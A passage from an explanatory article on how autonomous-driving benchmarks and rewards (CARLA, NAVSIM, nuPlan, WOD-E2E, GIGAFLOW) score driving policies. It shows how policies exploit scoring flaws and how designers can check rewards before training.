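Other teams seem to have learned to stop early too. On the CARLA Leaderboard's secret test routes, the entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed between 8.5 and 18.1 per cent of their routes, and they conclude that every good entry stopped early in some way, deliberately or not. The low percentages alone don't prove that teams did this on purpose, because a car that gets stuck would produce the same figure. But the Leaderboard's organisers also concluded that participants had begun trying to find "the best possible moment to stop".

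The Driving Score also depends heavily on route length. TransFuser++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres with one hazard each, but only about 1 on the long routes, where hazards are about as densely spaced. Most of the difference comes from the formula, which gives an expected score of 88 for a 150-metre route when I is 0.43. CaRL's score of 64 on routes of 1 to 2 km therefore can't be compared with either number.

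### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by I, the penalty per kilometre, regardless of how far the car drives. The expected score then rises in proportion to distance, so finishing the route is always best.

The organisers chose a different formula. Since March 2025, according to CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty has been

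1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …),

where n is the number of infractions of each kind and c is the weight for that kind. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, another vehicle 0.7, a static object 0.6, running a red light 0.4 and running a stop sign 0.25. For a single infraction this hardly changes anything. One pedestrian still halves the score, and one static object multiplies it by 0.625 instead of 0.65. The formulas diverge as infractions accumulate, because ten pedestrians leave a factor of 1/11 where the old rule left about 1/1,000.

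The table applies all three formulas to the earlier example, treating every infraction as a collision with a static object.

| Distance driven | Leaderboard 2.0 | Zimmerlin and colleagues' repair | Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 1.66 km | 6.1 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 km | 2.5 | 27.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 km | 0.24 | 54.7 | 10.6 |

Under the new rule, a car with a steady infraction rate scores 100x / (1 + kx), where k is the weighted sum of infractions it would collect over the whole route. This always increases with x, so stopping early no longer pays. The same holds when infractions come at random, provided that no weight is greater than 1, and 1.0 is the highest weight on the list. (The sample output in the documentation shows a penalty of 0.8 for a single red light, where the formula gives 0.71, so it may date from a different version.)

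The incentive to continue is weak for a poor driver, though. In the example, the second half of the route adds only one point.

A car that can tell a crash is coming can also still score higher by stopping. A car that has completed 60 per cent of the route without an infraction scores 60 if it stops there, but 50 if it carries on, hits one pedestrian and finishes. Most people would want the car to stop, so this may count as a merit of the formula. But a car that has already hit ten pedestrians by the 90 per cent mark scores 8.2 if it stops and 8.3 if it finishes the route and hits an eleventh. Driving on gives the higher score here because, under the new formula, each further infraction lowers the score by less.

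The fix that Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed has a similar drawback. Because it spreads infractions over distance, hitting one pedestrian on a completed 10 km route reduces the score from 100 to about 93, the same reduction as stopping 670 metres early. On a 150-metre route, the same collision would reduce it to about 1.

A collision can also lower the score more than once by causing further infractions. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) found in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that collisions make up most of TransFuser++'s infractions on Leaderboard routes, and that many timeouts and blocked cars follow directly from an earlier collision. Under version 2.1, a collision with a vehicle reduces the infraction factor to 0.59, and a timeout caused by that collision reduces it further to 0.48.

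Koran and colleagues gave the policy a warning signal from a separate collision detector. Route completion rose by 6.6 per cent and the infraction score by 19.2 per cent. The Driving Score rose by 14 per cent, less than the 27 per cent that multiplying these two gains would give. The Leaderboard multiplies route completion by the infraction score for each route before averaging, so a better infraction score on a route that the car barely started adds almost nothing.

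### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM, a benchmark related to nuPlan, combines safety, progress and comfort in much the same way but uses a much shorter test. The policy receives sensor data from a moment in a recorded drive and produces one plan for the next four seconds. A controller then steers a simulated car along the plan while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The score for each scene, as *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) sets it out, is

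N × R × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12.

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, and R is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. P is the car's progress relative to a reference planner's, T is 1 if the car passes a time-to-collision check, and C is 1 if it passes a comfort check. Causing a collision with another road user or leaving the drivable area makes the product zero, while hitting a static object halves it. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes that the benchmark multiplies these terms within each scene before averaging, so readers cannot calculate the total from the published averages of its parts.

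The weights determine how progress trades off against danger. A plan that passes every check but covers half the reference distance scores 79, and covering the full distance adds 21 points. Failing the time-to-collision check removes 42 points. A policy therefore raises its expected score by covering the full distance even if this increases its chance of failing the time-to-collision check by almost 50 percentage points, as long as no collision follows within the four seconds.

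NAVSIM's second version, also described in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, adds factors for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, as well as terms for lane keeping and two more kinds of comfort. It also does not penalize a policy for a failure that the human driver committed in the recording of the same scene.

### Training on the NAVSIM score

Developers now use the first version of the score as a reward. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model to predict the score and uses the prediction as the reward, so the reward has the model's errors in addition to the score's own.

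*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares published policies that learned by imitating human drivers with versions that reinforcement learning then optimised for NAVSIM's score or something close to it. It also measures qualities that the score doesn't include, such as heading jitter, which is the total of the abrupt changes of direction in a four-second plan, in radians.

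| Policy | NAVSIM score | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All five policies scored higher afterwards, but four kept to their lanes less well, and three planned paths with about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much jitter. The DiffusionDrive comparison is between two released versions that may differ in other ways.

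NoRD improved on nearly everything. Zhu and colleagues note that it started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes left to correct. It also chooses its plans from a fixed set derived from human driving, so it probably has few ways to produce a wobbling path. Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying near the recorded human path, which may be why its jitter hardly rose. Nobody has tested either explanation separately.

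### Three places where the score doesn't respond

Some driving behaviour does not affect the score at all. The first version of NAVSIM checks whether a car drives in the right direction but gives the result a weight of zero. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of otherwise matched plans, shifting one plan in each pair sideways into an oncoming lane. The shifted cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and the mean difference in score was 0.002 points out of 100.

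Direction compliance fell in both ReCogDrive policies after training, with a modest drop from 98.0 to 96.7 per cent in the smaller one. It rose for NoRD, so leaving a behaviour out of the score doesn't guarantee that it will get worse. Developers can also keep an unscored quantity in the training. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, for example, uses driving direction to select the plans that a policy should learn from.

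The comfort check passes any motion below fixed limits, so it does not reward driving more smoothly than those limits require. Only 0.14 per cent of the plans in the study failed it, so nearly every policy receives the same two-twelfths of the score from it. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, the newer DiffusionDrive generated several plans that tied for the highest score but differed in jitter.

Replacing the pass mark with a continuous comfort score would not have solved this. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores on plans that DiffusionDrive had already produced, and the newer version kept its advantage under all of them. A simulated car can't swerve as sharply as a jagged plan requires, so the controller that follows the plan smooths the path before the benchmark measures it. For the smaller ReCogDrive policy, training raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84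 m/s², but in the car's actual motion only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the newer DiffusionDrive's plans directly, they removed more than 70 per cent of the jitter, but the average score changed by less than one point.

Jitter that never reaches the wheels could reasonably be considered harmless if the car always drove with the same controller.

### Gains that reversed with a different controller

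To find out how much the results depended on the controller, Zhu and colleagues tested the policies in WorldEngine, a simulator in which the policy makes a new plan every half second for four seconds. They ran the same 288 scenes both with a controller that followed each plan, as in NAVSIM, and in playback, where the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The figures are average scores before and after reinforcement learning.

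| Policy | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

Training improved all four policies with the controller but made three of them much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 of the scenes with the controller, down from 66 before training, but in 111 with playback, up from 26.

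The records of an earlier playback test show how this happened. More than 80 per cent of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan usually raised that lower speed, by 2.2 m/s on average. If one plan slows the car from 10 m/s to 9, and the next revises the 9 to 11.2, the car speeds up even though each plan has it about to brake. Before training, the average revision was slightly downward.

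NAVSIM scores a single plan, so a policy trained on it is never trained on the result of postponing its braking. This may explain the pattern, but Zhu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. When they had the car follow its first plan for the whole four seconds without replanning, switching to playback barely changed Qwen-Drive's score, which suggests that the trouble comes from repeated replanning.

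The reversal shows that the gain depended on both the policy and the controller, so a team that changes the controller would have to measure again. It doesn't show that these policies would drive worse on a road, because playback is also unrealistic and leaves out the delays and limits of a real vehicle's controller.

The second version of NAVSIM offers a fairer test, because these policies had not trained on it and its official procedure also compares successive plans. The smaller ReCogDrive went from 27.8 to 27.0, the larger from 26.3 to 25.5, and Qwen-Drive from 30.3 to 30.6, but none of these changes was statistically clear. All three stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but the agreement between successive plans fell sharply, from about 76 to 33 per cent on the original scenes for the smaller ReCogDrive. NoRD rose from 17.8 to 25.7. Three of the four policies therefore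 improved clearly on the score they had trained for but not on a broader score for the same task.

A similar but milder effect appeared on nuPlan. Plan-R1, a policy trained on a variant of nuPlan's closed-loop score, gained 3.4 points with replayed traffic and 6.7 with reactive traffic. Its planned paths became steadier, and it left the drivable area less often. Its sharpest change in acceleration along the road became slightly harsher, though perhaps not enough for a passenger to notice, and nuPlan's pass-or-fail comfort term mostly did not register it. On balance, this looks like better driving.

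Even an improvement in one part of the score can be misleading. NAVSIM sets progress to zero in any scene where the car causes a serious collision or leaves the road. After training, NoRD passed those checks in about 11 per cent more of the scenes, so its reported progress rose even though its plans had become slower and shorter. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing progress together with the share of scenes that pass, and the measured motion as well as the pass marks.

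### Distance from a recorded human drive

An older way to judge a policy is to measure how far its planned path is from the path a human driver took in the same scene, averaged over the next few seconds. This takes little compute and needs no simulator, but it ignores the direction of the error. If the human passed a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare, a plan that runs one metre closer to the cyclist gets the same error as one that runs one metre further away, even though the first leaves 20 centimetres and the second leaves 2.2 metres.

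Staying close to the human path also doesn't guarantee good driving once other cars react. As a reference point for nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had a controller follow the recorded human path as closely as possible. It scored 93.5 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 80.3 when they reacted. The car covered the same share of its route in both tests, but the collision part of the score fell from 98.8 to 85.6 because the other cars were no longer where they had been when the human drove. CaRL, which was not trained to match the human path, scored 90.6 in reactive traffic.

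This is one reason researchers moved to simulation. Koran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that strong results on recorded data had still not led to reliable improvements in settings where a policy's actions affect what happens next.

### Disengagements and collisions on public roads

On a real road there is no reference planner and nobody can rerun the scene, so developers and regulators count events per mile. In tests with a safety driver on board, they often count disengagements, which occur when the driver takes over from the software or the software hands control back. More miles per disengagement is supposed to mean better software. Another measure is miles per collision.

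Both numbers depend on the safety driver, in opposite ways. Suppose a car's software makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 miles, and one of them would cause a crash if nobody stepped in.

| Safety driver | Takeovers | Miles per disengagement | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: steps in for every mistake and 300 false alarms | 400 | 250 | 0 |
| Relaxed: waits to see whether the car recovers | 20 | 5,000 | 1 |

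The software is the same in both rows. The relaxed driver's car scores 20 times better on miles per disengagement but worse on collisions. A company can improve its disengagement figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by testing on empty roads, but neither makes the software safer. Similarly, a low collision count during testing may be due more to an attentive human driver than to a good policy.

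Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over, so the crash rate becomes the main public measure.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo has the largest published record. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In figures it released that September, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 per cent lower, or about 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent.

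Waymo's choices affect these numbers, but most of the reduction remains without them. Waymo raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo made no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the reduction there was again 82 per cent.

Outside researchers also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% figure differs from Waymo's own partly because the study counted a different set of crashes.

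The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent and account for 88 of the roughly 180 injury crashes that Waymo's cars still had. The published totals include crashes regardless of fault and don't show whether the Waymo car was in front or behind. If it was mostly in front, most of these front-to-rear crashes would be ones where a human driver failed to stop, perhaps because the Waymo car braked unexpectedly.

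### Banned from the freeway without a crash

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes repeated entries into work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California over safety.

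Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to a November 2026 report in *Fortune*, so they would not have raised its crash rate. A car that drives through a closure without meeting anyone has the same crash record as one that takes the detour, even though driving through closures can endanger road workers on foot.

The department acted on the cars' behaviour itself. The 82 per cent figure could not have settled the matter, because Waymo's human comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. Crashes are also too rare to reveal a new fault quickly. Even at the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would drive about 265,000 miles between crashes, so a car could keep entering work zones for a long time before the count changed.

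None of this is evidence about the reward Waymo used in training, or about how much it relied on reinforcement learning. A car can enter a closure because it fails to recognise the cones, its map is out of date, or a hand-written rule doesn't cover the layout, and a perfect reward function would not prevent all of these errors.

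## Building a reward from the goal

Designers who want to reward the goal itself must first state it, but people want different things from the same car. A passenger in a hurry may welcome overtaking that frightens a cyclist. Knox and colleagues add that values and driving culture differ between regions, so the same car might need a different reward in another city.

Even progress towards the destination is hard to measure well. If it is measured as the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, because both average 50 per cent. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels. They suspect that a drop-off is usually worth least when it is far from both the starting point and the destination. The route-completion reward that Jaeger and colleagues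 designed has the same weakness, since both services would average 50 points.

Rewarding only arrival would rank the two services correctly, but a drop-off around the corner from the destination would score no higher than one ten kilometres away. The value of the last stretch also depends on the passenger. Someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car usually has no information about which it is.

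Other parts of the goal are just as hard to express as a reward. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, which have no common unit. Passengers can be frightened when a car brakes later than they would, even if there was never any danger. Surveys could record this, but people report their own experience unreliably, so Knox and colleagues suggest watching whether passengers use the service again. According to the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues, the main industry standard for comfort measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine.

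### A reward in money

Designers must weight quantities in different units before adding them, and they mostly set those weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead. The return of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. They knew of no driving policy trained this way.

Some of the prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. The figure applies to small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay 116 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay 11.6 million dollars to prevent one expected death.

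Suppose a rule that makes a car keep larger gaps adds one minute to a trip. If the passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the minute costs 33 cents. If preventing a death is valued at 11.6 million dollars and is the rule's only benefit, the rule is worth the delay only if it reduces the risk of death per trip by at least 33 cents divided by 11.6 million dollars, or about 3 in 100 million.

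For comparison, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, cite an average of 829,000 km between police-reported crashes in the United States, or about a 1 in 83,000 chance of a crash on a 10 km trip. If the gap rule prevented a tenth of these crashes, it would break even only if one in 42 of the prevented crashes would have killed someone. A reward in money would also count injuries and repairs, so the rule would break even if the average prevented crash would have cost $276,000. Cutting the delay from a minute to ten seconds would lower that figure to $46,000.

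There are serious objections to pricing lives like this. People with less money will pay less to avoid a risk, so a reward based on local incomes would protect pedestrians less in poor districts. Using one national figure avoids this. A harder objection to answer is that the passenger gains the minute while a pedestrian, who never agreed to the exchange, bears some of the risk. A price for small risks spread over many people also doesn't imply that 11.6 million dollars would make up for hitting a particular person the car can detect.

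Any reward that adds up time and crashes trades lives against minutes, which some people would refuse to do at all. Usually no one has checked how much time the reward treats as equal to a crash. In the intersection reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018, a collision carries the same penalty as 200 seconds of waiting, which is worth $1.11 if time is valued at $20 an hour.

### Ranked rules and constraints

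Designers can rank their aims instead of weighting them against each other. In a lexicographic order, the second aim matters only when two options tie on the first. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving policy for which Li and Czarnecki ranked correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort.

Under a strict ranking with safety at the top, a car must choose an hour-long route with a crash risk of 0.99 in a million over a ten-minute route with a risk of 1.00 in a million, and staying parked ranks above both. To avoid this, Li and Czarnecki give each aim a threshold. With a threshold of 2 in a million, both routes are safe enough and the car can take the faster one. But it would also accept a risk of 1.9 in a million over one of 0.1 in a million to save a single second, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

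Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks, which rank driving rules by priority, need no thresholds and can leave some pairs of rules unranked. A designer might put "do not hit people" above both "stay in the lane" and "obey the speed limit", and leave the last two unranked. The car looks for the plan with the least serious violations. Abouelazm and colleagues report that rulebooks have worked in planning software, and propose them as a basis for rewards. But reinforcement learning needs a number at each step, and a partial ranking doesn't supply one when two plans break different unranked rules.

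With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable crash rate and asks for the most progress possible while crashes stay below it. The training algorithm can then adjust the crash penalty itself, raising it whenever the policy crashes too often and lowering it when the policy is well within the limit. Checking a limit of one crash per 829,000 km takes millions of kilometres of simulated driving, and the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

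Jaeger and colleagues describe ending the drive at a collision as a hard constraint. It ensures that the best possible policy avoids crashes where it can, but a weaker policy that crashes still keeps the reward it collected beforehand. A designer can also put a safety rule in separate software that overrides the policy, rather than in the reward, as with the failsafe on Interstate 24. The rule then applies whatever the policy has learned, but it protects only against the dangers its formula covers.

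### Learning the reward from people

A designer can infer a reward from human driving instead of writing one. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which recorded drives score at least as high as the alternatives. Usually, many reward functions fit. A driver who stays two seconds behind a lorry may want that distance or may be waiting to overtake. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every drive equally good. The method therefore needs further assumptions to choose between reward functions.

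Knox and colleagues note that these methods traditionally learn only the weights of quantities the designer has already chosen. If the designer leaves out passenger comfort, the methods cannot add it, however much recorded driving they learn from. A neural network can learn the whole reward without such a list, but Abouelazm and colleagues warn that inverse reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power and varied recordings to work in new situations.

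Asking people to compare drives is another option. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) shows annotators two drives and asks which was more ethically appropriate. A reward model gives every step a number and adds them up to get a total R for each drive. It then predicts that the annotator will prefer drive A to drive B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

If the totals are 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is 88 per cent. The training error is −ln 0.88, about 0.13, if the annotator chooses A, and about 2.1 if the annotator chooses B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average error over all comparisons.

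Only the difference between the totals affects the predictions. If all the clips are 50 steps long, adding 0.1 points to every step raises each total by 5 and leaves every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether an uneventful step should be worth slightly more or slightly less than zero. This matters when a policy trains on the reward, because a crash may end the drive early. A positive value then rewards the car for staying on the road as long as possible, and a negative one can make crashing early score higher than continuing to drive.

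Annotators also see only what happened. A clip of a car tailgating at matched speed looks uneventful if the leader never brakes.

Preferences can also concern a driving style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) collect human drives in a chosen style, such as aggressive overtaking. Their planner proposes several paths for each scene and gets more reward the closer a path stays to the human one. They report that this made the planned driving more aggressive. Because they had few such drives and the reward captured only part of the style, they added an imitation term to keep the planner from losing its general driving ability. A passenger may well prefer the result, but the preferences of the people being overtaken were not collected.

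### The written reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats a designer's written reward as evidence about the goal. The method assumes that the designer chose the reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. For each possible goal, it estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this reward, and updates the goal's probability accordingly. Situations the designer never considered do not affect these probabilities.

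Suppose a designer rewarded average speed after testing it on a motorway without ramps. High speeds and short commutes go together there, so the reward is about equally good evidence for either goal. At a ramp, the two goals conflict. With the ten cars and the 3-kilometre journey from the earlier example, and a ramp car that arrives after ten minutes, the results are:

| Possible goal | Car merges | Car stops on the ramp |
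|---|---|---|
| High average speed | 25 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Short average commute | 120 s | 150 s |

When it is unclear whether the goal is speed or short commutes, a cautious policy would merge, because the worst error from merging is smaller. Merging loses about 7 per cent of speed if speed was the goal, whereas stopping makes commutes 25 per cent longer if short commutes were the goal.

The method depends on its list of possible goals. If short commutes aren't on the list, the policy will still stop on the ramp. With a very long list, almost any manoeuvre is bad for some goal, and a cautious policy may do nothing. Knox and colleagues describe the method as learning from rewards that designers chose by trial and error in several versions of a task, which should narrow the list.

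### One policy for many rewards

A designer can also choose the weights after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple did this with a policy trained in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. They used self-play, meaning that a single policy controls all the road users and learns from their encounters. Each road user gets its own random reward weights at the start of an episode, for things like reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, comfort and red lights. The policy observes the weights of the car it is driving but not those of other cars, so it has to cope with both careful and reckless drivers.

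The designer can set the weights after training, without retraining the policy. Lowering the weight on red lights, for example, makes the car more likely to run them. This is useful if preferences differ between cities or the price of fuel changes.

The policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days, without human driving data. It beat the best specialised software on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings. The benchmarks' criteria partly conflict. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations.

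In a long simulation, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for American drivers. But every car in that simulation had reward weights that favored safety, so the policy didn't face the reckless drivers it had trained with, or real ones.

The variety of drivers probably matters as much as the amount of training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies by self-play with fixed rewards for 100 billion steps. These policies almost never caused crashes among copies of themselves, but caused them more often among Intelligent Driver Model traffic. The paper credits GIGAFLOW's varied reward weights with closing this gap. *TerraZero* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomise the reward weights for each car.

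Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that adjusting the weights can't correct a badly defined term. They trained a similar but much smaller policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested it in CARLA with every penalty at its maximum. It still ran red lights. Of the 110 cases they inspected, most came from a difference between the two simulators' rules, but in 16 per cent the car had avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. They suggest adding a penalty for being in the intersection while the light is red.

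The reward had no term for giving way at stop lines. In 63 staged encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the result only once. None of these encounters ended in a collision, so a collision count would not have revealed the problem.

The weights also had uneven effects. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty beyond a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a car. A designer who wants a safer car therefore has to measure the effect of each setting.

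Self-play can also produce driving that people find hard to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by adding a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human drivers.

### Driving scored by human raters

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a Waymo benchmark that scores planned driving against human ratings. It contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each scene in the rated sets, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a violation of safety or traffic law or for a late reaction, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

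The Rater Feedback Score compares a policy's plan with the rated paths three and five seconds ahead. A plan that stays within set limits of a path gets that path's full rating. At 11 m/s or more, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. If the plan exceeds either limit, the rating is multiplied by 0.1^(e − 1), where e is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise errors after each is divided by its limit. The score uses the best match at each time, averages the two, and has a minimum of 4.

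If a plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, and far from the other two, it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, at three seconds and 10 at five seconds, for an average of 6.6.

This score allows for several good ways to handle a scene, whereas distance from a single human path allows for only one. Across 19 submissions, the two measures agreed only loosely. But the formula has gaps. A plan can be within a metre of the best path and still hit something that the path narrowly misses. Any plan that resembles none of the three paths gets a 4, whether it is sensible or drives into a wall.

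Xu and colleagues tested the score on four versions of a model that they expected to be progressively better, and the score rose in that order, from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that policies with higher scores crash less. The policies only submit plans for recorded scenes, so nothing in the scenes reacts to those plans.

A policy called Poutine used the score as its reward and reached 7.986, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded human path, reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the metric. But the two policies also used different training data, and Poutine was ranked by the same score it was trained on. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) listed scores of 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published results. The differences among these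 scores are small compared with the 2 points that a rater deducts for one unsafe action.

### A learned reward is still a proxy

A reward learned from people is still a proxy. A preference model predicts what annotators would choose, and a policy trained on it can learn behaviour that the model scores too highly. The model's mistakes may also be harder to find than those in a hand-written reward. Anyone who reads CARLA's original reward can see how little it deducts for damage, but a neural network could contain the same mistake without any single number that reveals it. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the goal, and they consider blind trust in one unacceptable for driving.

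A learned reward has the advantage that people can keep correcting it. They can judge drives by the newly trained policy, including behaviour that no human recording contains, and the designer can then update the reward and train again. Keeping the policy close to a base policy limits the damage from errors in the reward until the next update. But annotators must be able to see the harm. In a five-second clip, a car that has stopped permanently on a ramp looks like one waiting for a gap, so they need to see the whole journey or its travel time.

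### Checks before training

Whether people wrote the reward or a model learned it, a designer can test it before training. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, several of which need only pen and paper. Consider a short reward with three terms:

- v/20 points per second, where v is the speed in metres per second
- minus (1 − TTC/3) points per second while the time-to-collision is below 3 seconds
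- minus 10 points for a crash

The drive ends on arrival, at a crash or after ten minutes.

To find missing attributes, the designer lists the outcomes that matter and checks whether the reward includes each one. This reward has no term for arrival, traffic law, comfort or crashes between other cars. The policy could therefore run every red light without lowering its reward, as long as nothing came close to the car.

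The check for duplicates is meant to find outcomes that the reward counts twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a collision penalty combined with a charge for repairs, which both count the same damage. Here, the TTC term and the crash penalty both count a collision. A car that drives into a stationary obstacle without braking loses 1.5 points in the last three seconds and another 10 on impact. In a collision that the TTC formula doesn't detect, the car loses only the 10, though the collision may be just as bad.

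Next, the designer calculates the return of a few drives and compares the order with what people would want. On a 1 km route at 10 m/s, the results are:

| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Arrives, keeping a safe gap | 50 |
| Arrives, following 5 metres behind another car at the same speed | 50 |
| Drives into an obstacle halfway | 13.5 |
| Stays parked | 0 |
| Circles the block until time runs out | 300 |

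Circling scores six times as much as arriving, the crash scores higher than staying parked, and tailgating loses no points. Five drives were enough to reveal these problems, but Abouelazm and colleagues think that checking for unwanted incentives by hand is impractical in a task as complex as driving. They suggest starting with software that generates dangerous scenarios automatically.

One simple repair is to replace the speed term with 25 points for progress along the route and 25 for arrival, so that circling no longer earns points. This also solves the taxi problem, since always stopping halfway now scores 12.5, while completing half of the trips averages 25. A crash penalty above 12.5 would make crashing halfway score lower than staying parked, though passing the indifference-point test would require a far larger penalty.

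Tailgating is harder to fix. The designer could remove the duplicate by turning the TTC term into potential-based shaping, but such shaping can't change which drives score highest, so the tie would remain. The crash penalty itself can discourage tailgating, however, if the simulated traffic is unpredictable enough. In GIGAFLOW, up to 10 per cent of the cars brake sharply at random moments, and a car following 5 metres behind one of them is likely to hit it.
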